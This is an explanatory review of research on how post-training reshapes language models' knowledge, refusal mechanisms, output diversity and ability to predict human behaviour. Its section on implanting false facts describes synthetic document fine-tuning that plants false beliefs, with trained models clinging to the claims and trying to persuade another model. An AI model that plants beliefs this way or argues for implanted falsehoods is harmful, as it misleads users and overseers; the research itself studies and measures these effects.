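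Selection by human raters can therefore narrow a model without any reinforcement learning, so the dispute over how text-davinci-002 was trained matters less than it seemed to in 2022. Narrowness can also spread from one developer's models to another's. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, gwern points out that many companies use ChatGPT to generate or rewrite training data, so even models that have never been through RLHF imitate ChatGPT's narrowness.

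## Does tuning change what a model knows, or only what it says?

A model may store answers that it rarely gives, so a narrower range of answers doesn't show that it has lost any facts. To find out, researchers have to compare the insides of a base model and its tuned version, or test how easily the missing answers come back. Most of this research finds that ordinary tuning leaves stored facts largely in place. But further training can add false ones, and ordinary tuning sometimes leaves a model saying false things that nobody meant to teach it.

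### Where a model keeps a fact

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. It compares the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's tuned version, Instruct, and with a version that went through only the supervised stage of Tülu 3. It makes similar comparisons for Mistral 7B.

Their main tool was causal tracing, which swaps internal states between two runs of a model. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. Du and colleagues used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked the model to label each one TRUE or FALSE after four worked examples. They ran the true statement and saved its hidden states. Then they ran the false statement, replaced a single hidden state with its counterpart from the true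 run, and measured

log [ P(TRUE) / P(FALSE) ]

If swapping one hidden state makes the model label the Seattle statement true, that state carried information about where the city is. Repeating the swap for every layer and token maps where the model's answer depends on its stored knowledge.

The base and Instruct maps were nearly identical, with correlations from 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements about cities, number sizes, Spanish words and other facts. The supervised version's map matched the base map about as closely. One of the seven sets came from facts in the Tülu tuning data, so the result also holds for facts that the tuning covered. The figures for Mistral were similar, except for a correlation of −0.08 for its supervised version on negated Spanish translations. That model labelled false statements true with an average probability of 78%, so the method had little knowledge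 to trace.

These high correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem. The two statements in a pair differ only in their subject, so swapping the states of tokens before it can't change the answer in any model. Every model also has to produce its answer at the last token, so any two models that can do the task will have partly similar maps. Du and colleagues also set the lower half of each map's range to zero, which removes small differences. Even so, single points differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

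A map shows where a model stores a fact but not in what form, so the researchers also swapped hidden states between models. States from the base model almost always worked in the tuned one, but states from the tuned model often failed in the base one. The researchers concluded that tuning preserves the old representations and adds new ones that the base model can't use. A difference in scale alone could also explain some of the failures. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that in a different model family, Gemma 2, the tuned model's hidden states were larger overall.

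### The directions for truth and refusal

Du and colleagues then asked whether the models distinguish true from false statements in the same way. They averaged the hidden states for true statements and subtracted the average for false ones:

t = average state for true statements − average state for false statements

The result is a "truth direction", which a simple classifier can use to judge whether a model treats a new statement as true. The directions from the three Llama models were very similar. A classifier built from the base model and applied to the Instruct model classified statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for one built from the Instruct model itself. The two classifiers' accuracy differed by less than four percentage points on all six test sets, and the base model's classifier was often more accurate. Adding or subtracting the direction can also switch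 a model's answer about a statement between true and false, and the base model's direction worked about as well on the tuned models as their own directions did.

Refusal was different. The researchers used the same method to find a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Removing it from a model's hidden states should stop refusals, and adding it should cause them. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

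| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| Supervised version | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model, though it made the supervised version refuse 85% of harmless requests. Tuning had built a largely new mechanism for refusing but left the mechanism for judging truth mostly unchanged. We would expect this if developers mostly train for behaviour. Du and colleagues also found that a group of neurons that regulate confidence was largely unchanged, so these neurons can't explain why tuned models are more confident.

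All this evidence comes from small models and simple statements. A model that still identifies "Paris is in France" as true might have become worse at recalling an obscure date or combining several facts, and causal tracing on templated sentences would not detect that decline.

### Is tuning only a matter of style?

The findings on truth fit an older view, which *LIMA* (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough to tune a model. *LIMA* collected 1,000 varied prompts with answers in a uniform style, and training on them was enough to turn a base model into a strong assistant.

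*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) supported the same view by comparing models token by token. It had a tuned Llama 2 answer a question, then gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly the base model ranked the token that the tuned model had chosen next. At most positions the two models had the same first choice, and the differences were mainly in stylistic words. However, the base model was always continuing text that the tuned model had written, which made the models look more alike than they would if each had written its own answer. For example, if a tuned model begins by apologising, a base model will readily predict the rest of the refusal, even if it would never have started one.

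Part of the later dispute was about what the hypothesis means. Critics, Lambert among them, took it to imply that a few examples should bring a model to its best performance, and pointed out that performance often keeps rising with more training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague terms with a measurable quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they defined

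C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on T using θ

The program can include a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. If a very short program is enough, most of what the task requires must already be in the model. The minimum length is impossible to compute, so each program the researchers found gives only an upper limit.

Those limits were low. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, all three base models scored below 30% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. These experiments mostly used copies of the models from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before developers add much assistant-like data, so such data is unlikely to explain the result.

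Half a kilobyte is too little to teach a network arithmetic, so the ability must already have been there. This shows that very little tuning can be enough to bring out an ability, but a full post-training run may change much more. For the small model SmolLM3, the base version's best mathematics score with any method tried was 58.4%, while the fully tuned version reached 82.8%. Part of that gain may be because post-training included GSM8K's training problems.

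*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) had been less favourable to the hypothesis. It counted as superficial only what a base model can gain when its final layer is retrained, and found that this was not enough for mathematical reasoning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replied that there is no reason to restrict superficial changes to the final layer, and that the method produced neither short programs nor high scores. Their reply is fair, but it also shows how much the verdict depends on the definition of "superficial".

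Factual recall tests more directly what a model knows. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without reasoning first. They removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in training. Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, and OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 gained 13 to 14 points. After supervised tuning on the same training questions, Llama scored 29.5%.

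Since the training contained none of the tested facts, the models must mostly have known the answers already. Before the training, the right answer often turned up only if the researchers sampled many times. One or two attempts from the trained model were often as good as 16 or 32 from the original, and with 256 attempts the original model nearly caught up. The chance that training would repair a wrong answer also depended on how often the right one had appeared in 128 earlier samples:

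| Right answers among 128 samples before training | Share repaired by training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

A model can get some answers right by luck in 256 attempts, especially if there are few plausible ones, so this test probably overstates how much the original models knew. The models also made no real gain on SimpleQA, a set of harder questions that they could rarely answer before. Still, the pattern matches the elicitation view's prediction, and it means tuning can bring what a model says closer to what it has stored. All three models had already been through instruction tuning, so the study can't show whether that earlier tuning had made them unable to give some of the right answers.

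Comparisons with true base models support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models' knowledge of real-world statistical distributions. In every model family it compared, the tuned model matched or beat its base version overall, although tuning lowered the scores of DeepSeek and Gemma 3 on a few tasks. On several tasks the score rose from zero, which suggests that the base model had trouble with the form of the question rather than its content. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) found that reasoning models beat their base versions at recalling structured knowledge. It contrasts this with earlier reports that RLHF lowered scores on factual tests, and suggests that any loss may depend on the kind of recall.

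Tuning updates the same weights that hold a model's knowledge, so it isn't a removable layer over an unchanged model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes this point with the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose censorship lies partly in filters outside the model and partly in the weights, so removing the filters doesn't remove all of it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that the method of tuning doesn't determine whether a model gains new abilities or only makes more use of those it had. Supervised tuning on good enough demonstrations can teach a model something it would never have produced, and reinforcement learning under a strong KL penalty may only amplify what was already there.

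### Comparing features before and after tuning

Researchers have also looked for concepts that exist only in the tuned model. A hidden state mixes many concepts together, and a sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them by rewriting each hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a list of thousands. A crosscoder does this for two models at once:

base state ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

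tuned state ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

Here f₁ is how active the first feature is, and b₁ and c₁ are the vectors that represent it in the untuned and tuned models. (Both sums also include a constant.) If a feature's b is zero, the feature seems to exist only in the tuned model. Earlier researchers had found many such features and thought tuning had created them.

Minder and colleagues showed that most of these were artefacts. Training penalises the usual crosscoder for long vectors, so when a feature is weaker in the base model, its b can shrink to zero even though the base model still uses it. A crosscoder can also describe one concept with different features in the two models, which makes a shared concept look new. To detect these artefacts, the researchers rescaled each supposedly new feature to fit the base model's hidden states as closely as possible. The best scale for a really new feature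 would be close to zero, but most of the 3,176 candidates in Gemma 2 2B failed this test.

A different training rule largely solved the problem, and the features that remained were easy to interpret. Several were related to different kinds of refusal. Others were active on questions about the model's own feelings, requests for a summary, or false statements by the user. About 40% were active mainly on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, which fits the finding that the chat format alone accounts for some of the calibration error in tuned models.

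Minder and colleagues then added these features to the base model's hidden states, ran the result through the upper layers of the tuned model, and measured the gap between this output and the tuned model's normal output. Over the first nine tokens they measured, adding the half of the features most specific to the tuned model closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%. With no features added, the gap was more than three times as large over those early tokens as over whole answers, so much of tuning's effect is on how an answer begins.

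The features that tuning adds concern how to behave as an assistant far more than facts about the world. But the crosscoder left much of the difference between the base and tuned models unexplained over longer answers, and the main experiments covered only one layer of a small model. The method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same features across 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on mathematics. Only about ten features changed much, mostly in late layers. Those that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and the start of a new step, while some that responded to the objects and units in a problem grew weaker. When the grader required the right format, adding the strengthened features to the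 starting model raised its score from 5% to 19%, compared with 17.5% after full training. The score for correct answers in any format changed much less.

Longer training improved the reasoning somewhat. After 2,000 more steps, accuracy counting answers in any format rose from 30% to 41%. The starting model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, was already tuned, so these features show what reinforcement learning adds to a tuned model, not how tuning as a whole changes a base model.

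### Learning new facts

Ordinary supervised tuning is a poor way to teach a model new facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues tuned models to answer factual questions from memory and varied the share of examples whose answers the models didn't already know. The models learned these unfamiliar examples much more slowly than the familiar ones. Once they had learned them, they gave more false answers to other questions, in proportion to the number of unfamiliar examples learned.

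The new facts were true, so the models were not repeating them when they gave false answers. A plausible explanation is that the training taught the models to answer whether or not they knew. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes later research that supports this, which found that tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers their training data gave to such questions. Other researchers found that models become more likely to produce newly learned names, even in unrelated contexts. Tuning can therefore distort a model's answers even when the training data is accurate.

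### Implanting a false fact

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic developed a much more effective method, synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that all presuppose a claim. Developers then train the target model to predict these documents, as in pretraining. The documents need not contain conversations, so a model that later repeats the claim to a user has carried it over from one kind of text to another.

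But a model can repeat a claim without believing it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models believe implanted claims. For each of 24 false claims, they trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a special tag at the start of each document, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. For comparison, they tried a persuasive system prompt and editing the weights associated with a particular fact.

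One of the claims was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model applied it, the researchers asked it for code to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. For most claims, the model passed this kind of test when the claim came from the documents or the system prompt, but not when it came from the edited weights.

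The researchers then tested whether the models would abandon the false claims. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The models with a system prompt often abandoned the claim, but the models trained on documents mostly kept to it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning didn't correct the error either. Qwen 3 32B, trained on the cake claim, wrote in its reasoning that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

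How well the method worked depended on how plausible the claim was.

| Kind of claim | Example | Held under pressure? | Distinguishable inside the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly | No |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly | In 2 of 5 cases |
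| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air | Mostly | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that relied on it. The model evidently still contained both versions of the law, and the request determined which one it used.

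The last column of the table comes from a strict test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then trained a classifier to tell false statements from true ones using the model's hidden states. They always tested it on a subject it hadn't been trained on. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising synthetic material. Still, it might detect a difference even if the model believed the false facts. For instance, the synthetic documents contained unusually many expressions of surprise, and the classifier may have responded to that.

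An ordinary truth classifier, similar to the one in Du and colleagues' study, gave a very different result. It classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, even when the claims came only from a system prompt. But models gave up the system-prompt claims under pressure, so a truth direction seems to track what a model is treating as true at the moment, which may differ from what it has stored. Du and colleagues found that tuning preserves this direction. This shows that the mechanism for judging statements survives, but it is weaker evidence that each judgement stays the same.

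The behavioural tests have weaknesses too. Slocum and colleagues used another language model to judge the answers and left out the ambiguous ones, which may make the beliefs look firmer than they are. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicates some of Anthropic's earlier results, argues that measurement is the main problem because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs, and different tests pick up different tendencies.

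It is also harder to get the same effect without changing the model for each claim. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training models to accept whatever facts appear in a marked part of the prompt. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the resulting beliefs were less resistant to argument than beliefs produced by training on documents.

Developers can also use synthetic documents to shape a model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were meant to have, before tuning them as assistants. Two models that then received identical tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had seen. So what a model learns from ordinary tuning depends partly on its earlier training.

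### Gemini and the date

Deliberately implanting a claim takes tens of thousands of consistent documents, but Google's Gemini models acquired a false one unintentionally. When a document is dated 2026, their reasoning or answers sometimes cast doubt on whether the year is 2026. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* traced most of this doubt to supervised tuning.

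The researchers measured the problem by giving models 800 prompts to summarise documents dated 2026 and counting how often the models expressed doubt about the date. They then tuned several copies of the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 tuning data, changing only the answers. One copy learned from the original Olmo answers, which two other reasoning models had written, and another learned from answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The date confusion persisted in the copy that learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro but not in the one that learned from the Olmo answers, so the answers must have caused the difference.

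Most of the effect came from 734 prompts where one of the answers mentioned a date. The confusion appeared when the researchers used Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest, and it went away when they did the reverse. Deleting the 734 prompts and keeping Gemini's answers for the others barely reduced the confusion.

Deleting the examples that directly teach the model how to respond to dates leaves it to infer a response from the remaining answers, and it still picks up Gemini's habit. Google DeepMind considers two explanations but doesn't yet know which is right. The remaining answers may contain milder signs of the habit that the filter missed, or they may portray an assistant so much like Gemini that the model infers the rest of its character. Google DeepMind did find evidence against a third explanation, that the habit passes through hidden patterns in unrelated data.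 Such transfer is thought to require a teacher and student with the same initial weights, and these two had different ones.

Reinforcement learning probably has little to do with it. In a companion post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the same team compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions given only supervised tuning, and found them very similar across its safety tests.

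It is less clear whether the date confusion is a false belief in the sense Slocum and colleagues tested. A model whose pretraining data ends before 2026 has some reason to treat the date as unlikely, and tuning may only determine whether it says so. Google DeepMind measured what the models wrote but did not test whether they would also get the date wrong when working out someone's age or setting a deadline. Indirect tests like these would show whether the mistake is more than a habit of speech.

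Unlike with deliberate implantation, nobody had chosen the claim, so there was no set of false documents to find and remove. The remedy that worked was to keep the date prompts and replace their answers with answers from a model without the problem.

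## Do tuned models predict text and people less well?

A model can keep its factual knowledge after tuning and still assign less accurate probabilities to what people write and do. Pretraining trains a model to predict human text, including its mistakes and habits, whereas developers tune models to give good answers. A model used to forecast how voters will answer a survey, or where students will go wrong in an exercise, has to predict people's mistakes too.

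### The responses of 208,021 people

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript records one person's whole session in words, including the instructions, every question and every response. In one experiment, participants saw strings of letters such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk", and pressed one key if the string was an English word and another if it was not.

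The researchers scored models by log loss only on the participants' responses. A model predicts each response from the whole transcript up to that point, including the participant's earlier answers, so it can pick up that person's habits as the session goes on.

They compared base models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with their tuned versions, and reported each difference as Cohen's d:

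d = (average loss of tuned model − average loss of base model) / standard deviation of the losses

Averaged over all experiments, d was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with extra training on images. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison.

These effects are smaller than the d of 0.2 that psychologists conventionally call small. If the losses followed two bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen loss from the tuned model exceeded one from the base model 53% of the time, compared with 50% for identical models. But d can be small even when the difference is very consistent, because some human responses are far easier to predict than others, which makes the standard deviation large. No model came close to predicting people reliably. The best, the base version of Qwen 2.5 72B, had an average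 loss of 1.557, which is the loss from assigning a probability of about 21% to each response people gave.

The gap has grown over time, at least in the Qwen family. For instruction-tuned models, d was 0.02 in Qwen 2, 0.04 in Qwen 2.5, 0.13 in Qwen 3 and 0.16 in Qwen 3.5. It grew even though developers now put more assistant-like text into pretraining, which should make base and tuned models more alike. The base models improved over the same period, so the newer tuned models are not necessarily worse than the older ones in absolute terms.

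Overconfidence may well account for much of the tuned models' extra loss, but it can't be the whole explanation. People's choices are noisy, so a model that puts 99% on one answer incurs a large loss whenever someone picks another. If tuning had only sharpened the probabilities, the most likely answer would have stayed the same, and so would the share of human choices that the model guesses correctly. Binz and colleagues found that this share also fell in the experiments with a fixed set of options. Adjusting each tuned model's temperature to fit the human data would show how much of the extra loss comes from sharpening.

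The chat format doesn't explain the gap either. The main results come from plain transcripts for every model, because the tuned models did even worse with their usual chat templates.

Tuned models lost accuracy in every area of psychology that the researchers examined, with the largest losses in reasoning and the psychology of language. The researchers suggest that base models pick up the shortcuts and biases in human reasoning, and that training for correct answers then removes them. Adding details about the participant, such as age, nationality and clinical diagnosis, barely changed the fit of either base or tuned models (d between −0.02 and 0.02).

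Further training with a different target can also improve the fit. Centaur is a Llama model fine-tuned on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. On tasks outside its training data, it predicted people better than its base model did, with an average d of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. This gain is more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning.

A smaller experiment more cleanly isolates the effect of which answers a model is tuned on. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) describes tuning a model on a rule-learning task with either the correct answers or the answers people had given. The model tuned on correct answers became more accurate, but its answers correlated poorly with people's. The one tuned on people's answers matched them closely, including on rules it hadn't seen.

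### When tuned models predict people better

Training for correct answers should harm predictions less, or even improve them, where people behave roughly as a textbook recommends. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found evidence of this when 120 pairs of base and tuned models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games: whether to accept a share of some money, agree to a price, believe a seller or cooperate with a partner.

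For each decision, the researchers read off the probabilities of the possible answers, such as "accept" and "reject". They then calculated how strongly each model's probabilities correlated with what people did, and counted which model in each pair did better. They left out pairs in which either model mostly produced something other than a decision, or in which both predicted poorly. Base models won 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons. The picture changes when the first round is separated from the later ones, or when there is only one round:

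| Decisions | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Price negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Price negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion by a seller, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion by a seller, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Games with a single round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

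Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning pushes a model's predictions towards what people ought to do. In the single-round games, human choices correlated fairly well with the equilibrium that game theory recommends (0.62). The tuned models' predictions also correlated more strongly with the equilibrium than the base models' did (0.41 against 0.28 on average). In later rounds of multi-round games, people retaliate, return favours and remember who lied to them, so the equilibrium predicts their choices poorly.

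The base models kept their lead in the repeated games whether both models in a pair received plain text or both received the tuned model's chat template. Asking the models to predict what a human would do, or to play selfishly, made little difference.

The size of the base models' advantage varied by game, which counts of wins don't show. In the largest models, the base model's median advantage in correlation was a substantial 0.43 for price negotiation and 0.36 for bargaining, but only 0.11 for the repeated cooperation and coordination games. The paper's extremely small p-values also overstate the certainty, because the 235 comparisons aren't independent; 97 of them come from the Qwen family.

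The tuned models' wins show that tuning hadn't caused general damage to their ability to predict people. The researchers argue that the wins also rule out forgetting as the main cause, because forgetting would have made the models worse at everything. That claim is too strong, because forgetting could affect long and unusual exchanges first and spare simple ones.

They also seem to conflict with Psych-201, where tuning reduced the fit in every area, including economic games and risky choices, although the two projects share some data. The most likely reason for the difference is that they use different measures. Log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily, while correlation barely does. Suppose people cooperate 80% of the time in one game and 60% in another, and a tuned model predicts 99% and 70%. The model has ranked the games correctly, which helps its correlation, but it will have a high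 log loss on the first.

### Predicting ordinary text

The earlier, more general version of this worry is about text of any kind. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured the perplexity of Llama 2, the first OLMo and chat models built from them on nine collections of text. Three were typical pretraining sources (Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers), two were news stories and papers published after the models were developed, and four contained instructions or conversations with chatbots.

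The tuned models had higher perplexity on all nine collections. This is unsurprising for web pages, but the results for the last four collections are more informative, because developers had tuned the models on very similar material. Li and colleagues infer that tuning does something other than teach a model to predict good assistant text.

As with Psych-201, higher perplexity might only mean that the probabilities were too sharp. The researchers therefore ran a test that uses only the order in which each model ranks possible words. They took passages from LAMBADA, a set of stories whose last word is predictable only from the whole passage, and counted how many wrong words each model ranked above the right one.

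| Llama 2 model | Final word exactly right | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| 7B chat | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| 70B base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| 70B chat | 66.5% | 8.6 |

Changing the temperature can't alter how a model ranks words, so tuning had changed more than the sharpness of its predictions. But the larger chat model predicted the exact word almost as often as its base model did. Most of its decline was further down the ranking, among words it would rarely have produced anyway.

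A newer model may show the same effect. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* reports that the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 17.9% on LAMBADA after supervised tuning and 16.1% after DPO, while its score on a set of school science questions rose from 36.0% to 40.2%. The evidence is weak because the fall was only about two points, in one small model.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a little more training would restore the lost ability. They trained both the base and the tuned models further on text from the same nine sources, and the tuned models still did worse. They cautiously describe this as evidence that the ability is "not trivial" to recover. The base models started ahead and received the same extra training, so the remaining gap doesn't show that the tuned models could never have caught up.

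The paper's explanation for the loss starts with how tuned models write. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. They let the tuned models choose from a wider range of tokens than the base models, so that both produced about the same variety of short phrases. Even so, a tuned model's answers to the same prompt shared long passages. On average, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in about 60% of them.

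To see where the shared passages fell, they aligned the 100 answers with software that biologists use to compare DNA sequences. They defined "anchor spans" as strings of at least 30 characters that occurred at the same place in at least a fifth of the answers. When asked how Python and JavaScript differ, for example, a tuned model produced several anchor spans in the same order in nearly every answer, with freer text between them. The base model produced none. The researchers think the spans act as an outline, which keeps a long answer on course but makes the model worse at predicting documents that follow a different outline.

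The tuned models were also much better at predicting their own text. When they continued their own writing, their most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. On text by people, though, the tuned models gave non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did. So the narrowing occurs when a tuned model writes its own answer. When it predicts someone else's text, its extra loss seems to come from spreading probability over the wrong words, which the outline theory doesn't explain very well.

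The paper attributes all of this to RLHF, but it compared only the first and last models in each pipeline. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the stages separately, using the branching factor, roughly the number of tokens a model is effectively choosing between at each step. On a story-writing task, supervised tuning lowered the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by 42.3%, and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%. In a separate pipeline that included RLHF, supervised tuning caused the largest drop, from 4.05 to 2.35. Much of the effect that the 2024 paper attributes to RLHF may therefore have come from the supervised stage before it.

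### Learning from examples in the prompt

The best recent replication of the loss in text prediction comes from *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), though its aim was to study how well models adjust their predictions to new information in a prompt, an ability it calls in-context steerability.

Examples in a prompt usually identify a task the model can already do. A few translated sentences show that the task is translation, but the model learned both languages in training. If the examples are one person's film ratings, however, the model has to infer that person's taste from them. Suppose a prompt reports ten flips of a bent coin, eight of them heads. A forecaster who began with no idea of the bias should now put the chance of heads at 75%. If that is the true chance, the forecast has an expected log loss of 0.56, compared with 0.69 for a forecaster who ignored the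 flips and stayed at 50%, and 1.16 for one who jumped to 99%.

The researchers collected more than 90 such tasks from over 40 sources, including individual people's survey answers, their preferences between chatbots, poems in a given form and draws from random distributions. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. To avoid disadvantaging the tuned models, they tried three prompt formats with each and kept the best result. For comparison, they ran the same experiment on eight ordinary tests of knowledge and ability.

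| Measure | Comparisons | Tuned model worse | No clear difference | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability, accuracy | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Steerability, loss on free text | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Ordinary tests, accuracy | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

(In the first and last rows, the paper's counts add up to one fewer than its totals.) Two of the seven wins were on predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, which is close to what developers tune these models for.

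The tuned models could still use examples on the ordinary tests, so they hadn't lost the general ability to learn from a prompt. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning gives a model expectations too strong for a few examples to overturn, or that tuning includes too many tasks with a single right answer. They didn't test these explanations.

The free-text results confirm the 2024 finding on newer models, including for assistant text. The tuned models predicted chatbot replies from the website Chatbot Arena less well than their base versions did. The average loss for a whole reply was 125 for base Gemma and 259 for tuned Gemma, 124 and 169 for Qwen, and 133 and 149 for Llama.

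The results also suggest that most of the rise in loss on multiple-choice tasks after tuning comes from overconfidence. In predicting individual people's answers to the World Values Survey, tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4% but raised its loss from 1.50 to 4.10. The tuned model picked the right answer almost as often, but it assigned far too much probability to its picks. The drop in accuracy agrees with Psych-201, but it would be misleading to treat the large rise in loss as an equally large decline in the model's ability to identify people's answers.

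### How spectrum tuning works

Sorensen and colleagues then used similar tasks to train models. Spectrum tuning is a form of supervised tuning that starts from a base model. Each training sequence consists of a description of a task followed by many examples from it in random order. An example has an output y, such as a person's answer, and may have an input x, such as the question. The loss counts only the outputs:

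loss = −Σ log p(yₖ | description, x₁, y₁, …, xₖ)

where the sum runs over all the examples in the sequence. The model never gets credit for predicting the description or the questions.

The model predicts the first output from the description alone. Many answers are possible, so it does best by spreading its probability over them in proportion to how likely each one is. By the tenth output, it also has nine earlier outputs from the same person or process, and it lowers its loss by adjusting to them. In a fifth of the sequences, the researchers removed the description and didn't count the first output, so the model had to infer the task from the examples. They trained on each sequence only once. With repeated passes, a model could memorise which answer came up instead of learning how often each one does.

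The test tasks came from sources that weren't used in training. The table averages over the three model families. Losses and accuracy are relative to the spectrum-tuned model, and the distance measures how far a model's probabilities are from the true spread of answers, with 0 for a perfect match.

| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on multiple-choice tasks | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
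| Accuracy on multiple-choice tasks | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Loss on free-text tasks | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Distance from the true spread | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Different valid answers per 100, from a description | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| The same, with three examples added | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

Spectrum tuning beat the base model on multiple-choice loss in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. On free text, it tied the base model in 28 comparisons, won four and lost one. In matching the true spread of answers, it won ten comparisons, tied ten and lost one. It was also usually the best calibrated of the three.

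Part of the advantage over base models comes from following instructions. When given only a description, the base models wrote a valid answer less than 20% of the time, so they couldn't produce many different valid ones. They nearly caught up when given three examples. The comparison with the instruction-tuned models is more informative, because those models followed the description but kept giving the same few answers. Gemma's instruction-tuned version averaged about six different valid answers in 100 attempts.

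Training on the spectrum data gave results closer to the true spread than training on an equal amount of data from ordinary tests of ability in the same format (a distance of 0.086, compared with 0.111). Both samples were a tenth of the full size, which is why neither reached 0.069.

In another variant, they started from the instruction-tuned models instead of the base models. The distance was again 0.069, and the other measures were only slightly worse than with a base model. Evidently, the spread of answers that instruction tuning had suppressed was not hard to restore. This result is more encouraging than the retraining experiment of Li and colleagues. But spectrum tuning directly trains the skill it restores, and nobody has shown that it also restores the ability to predict arbitrary documents.

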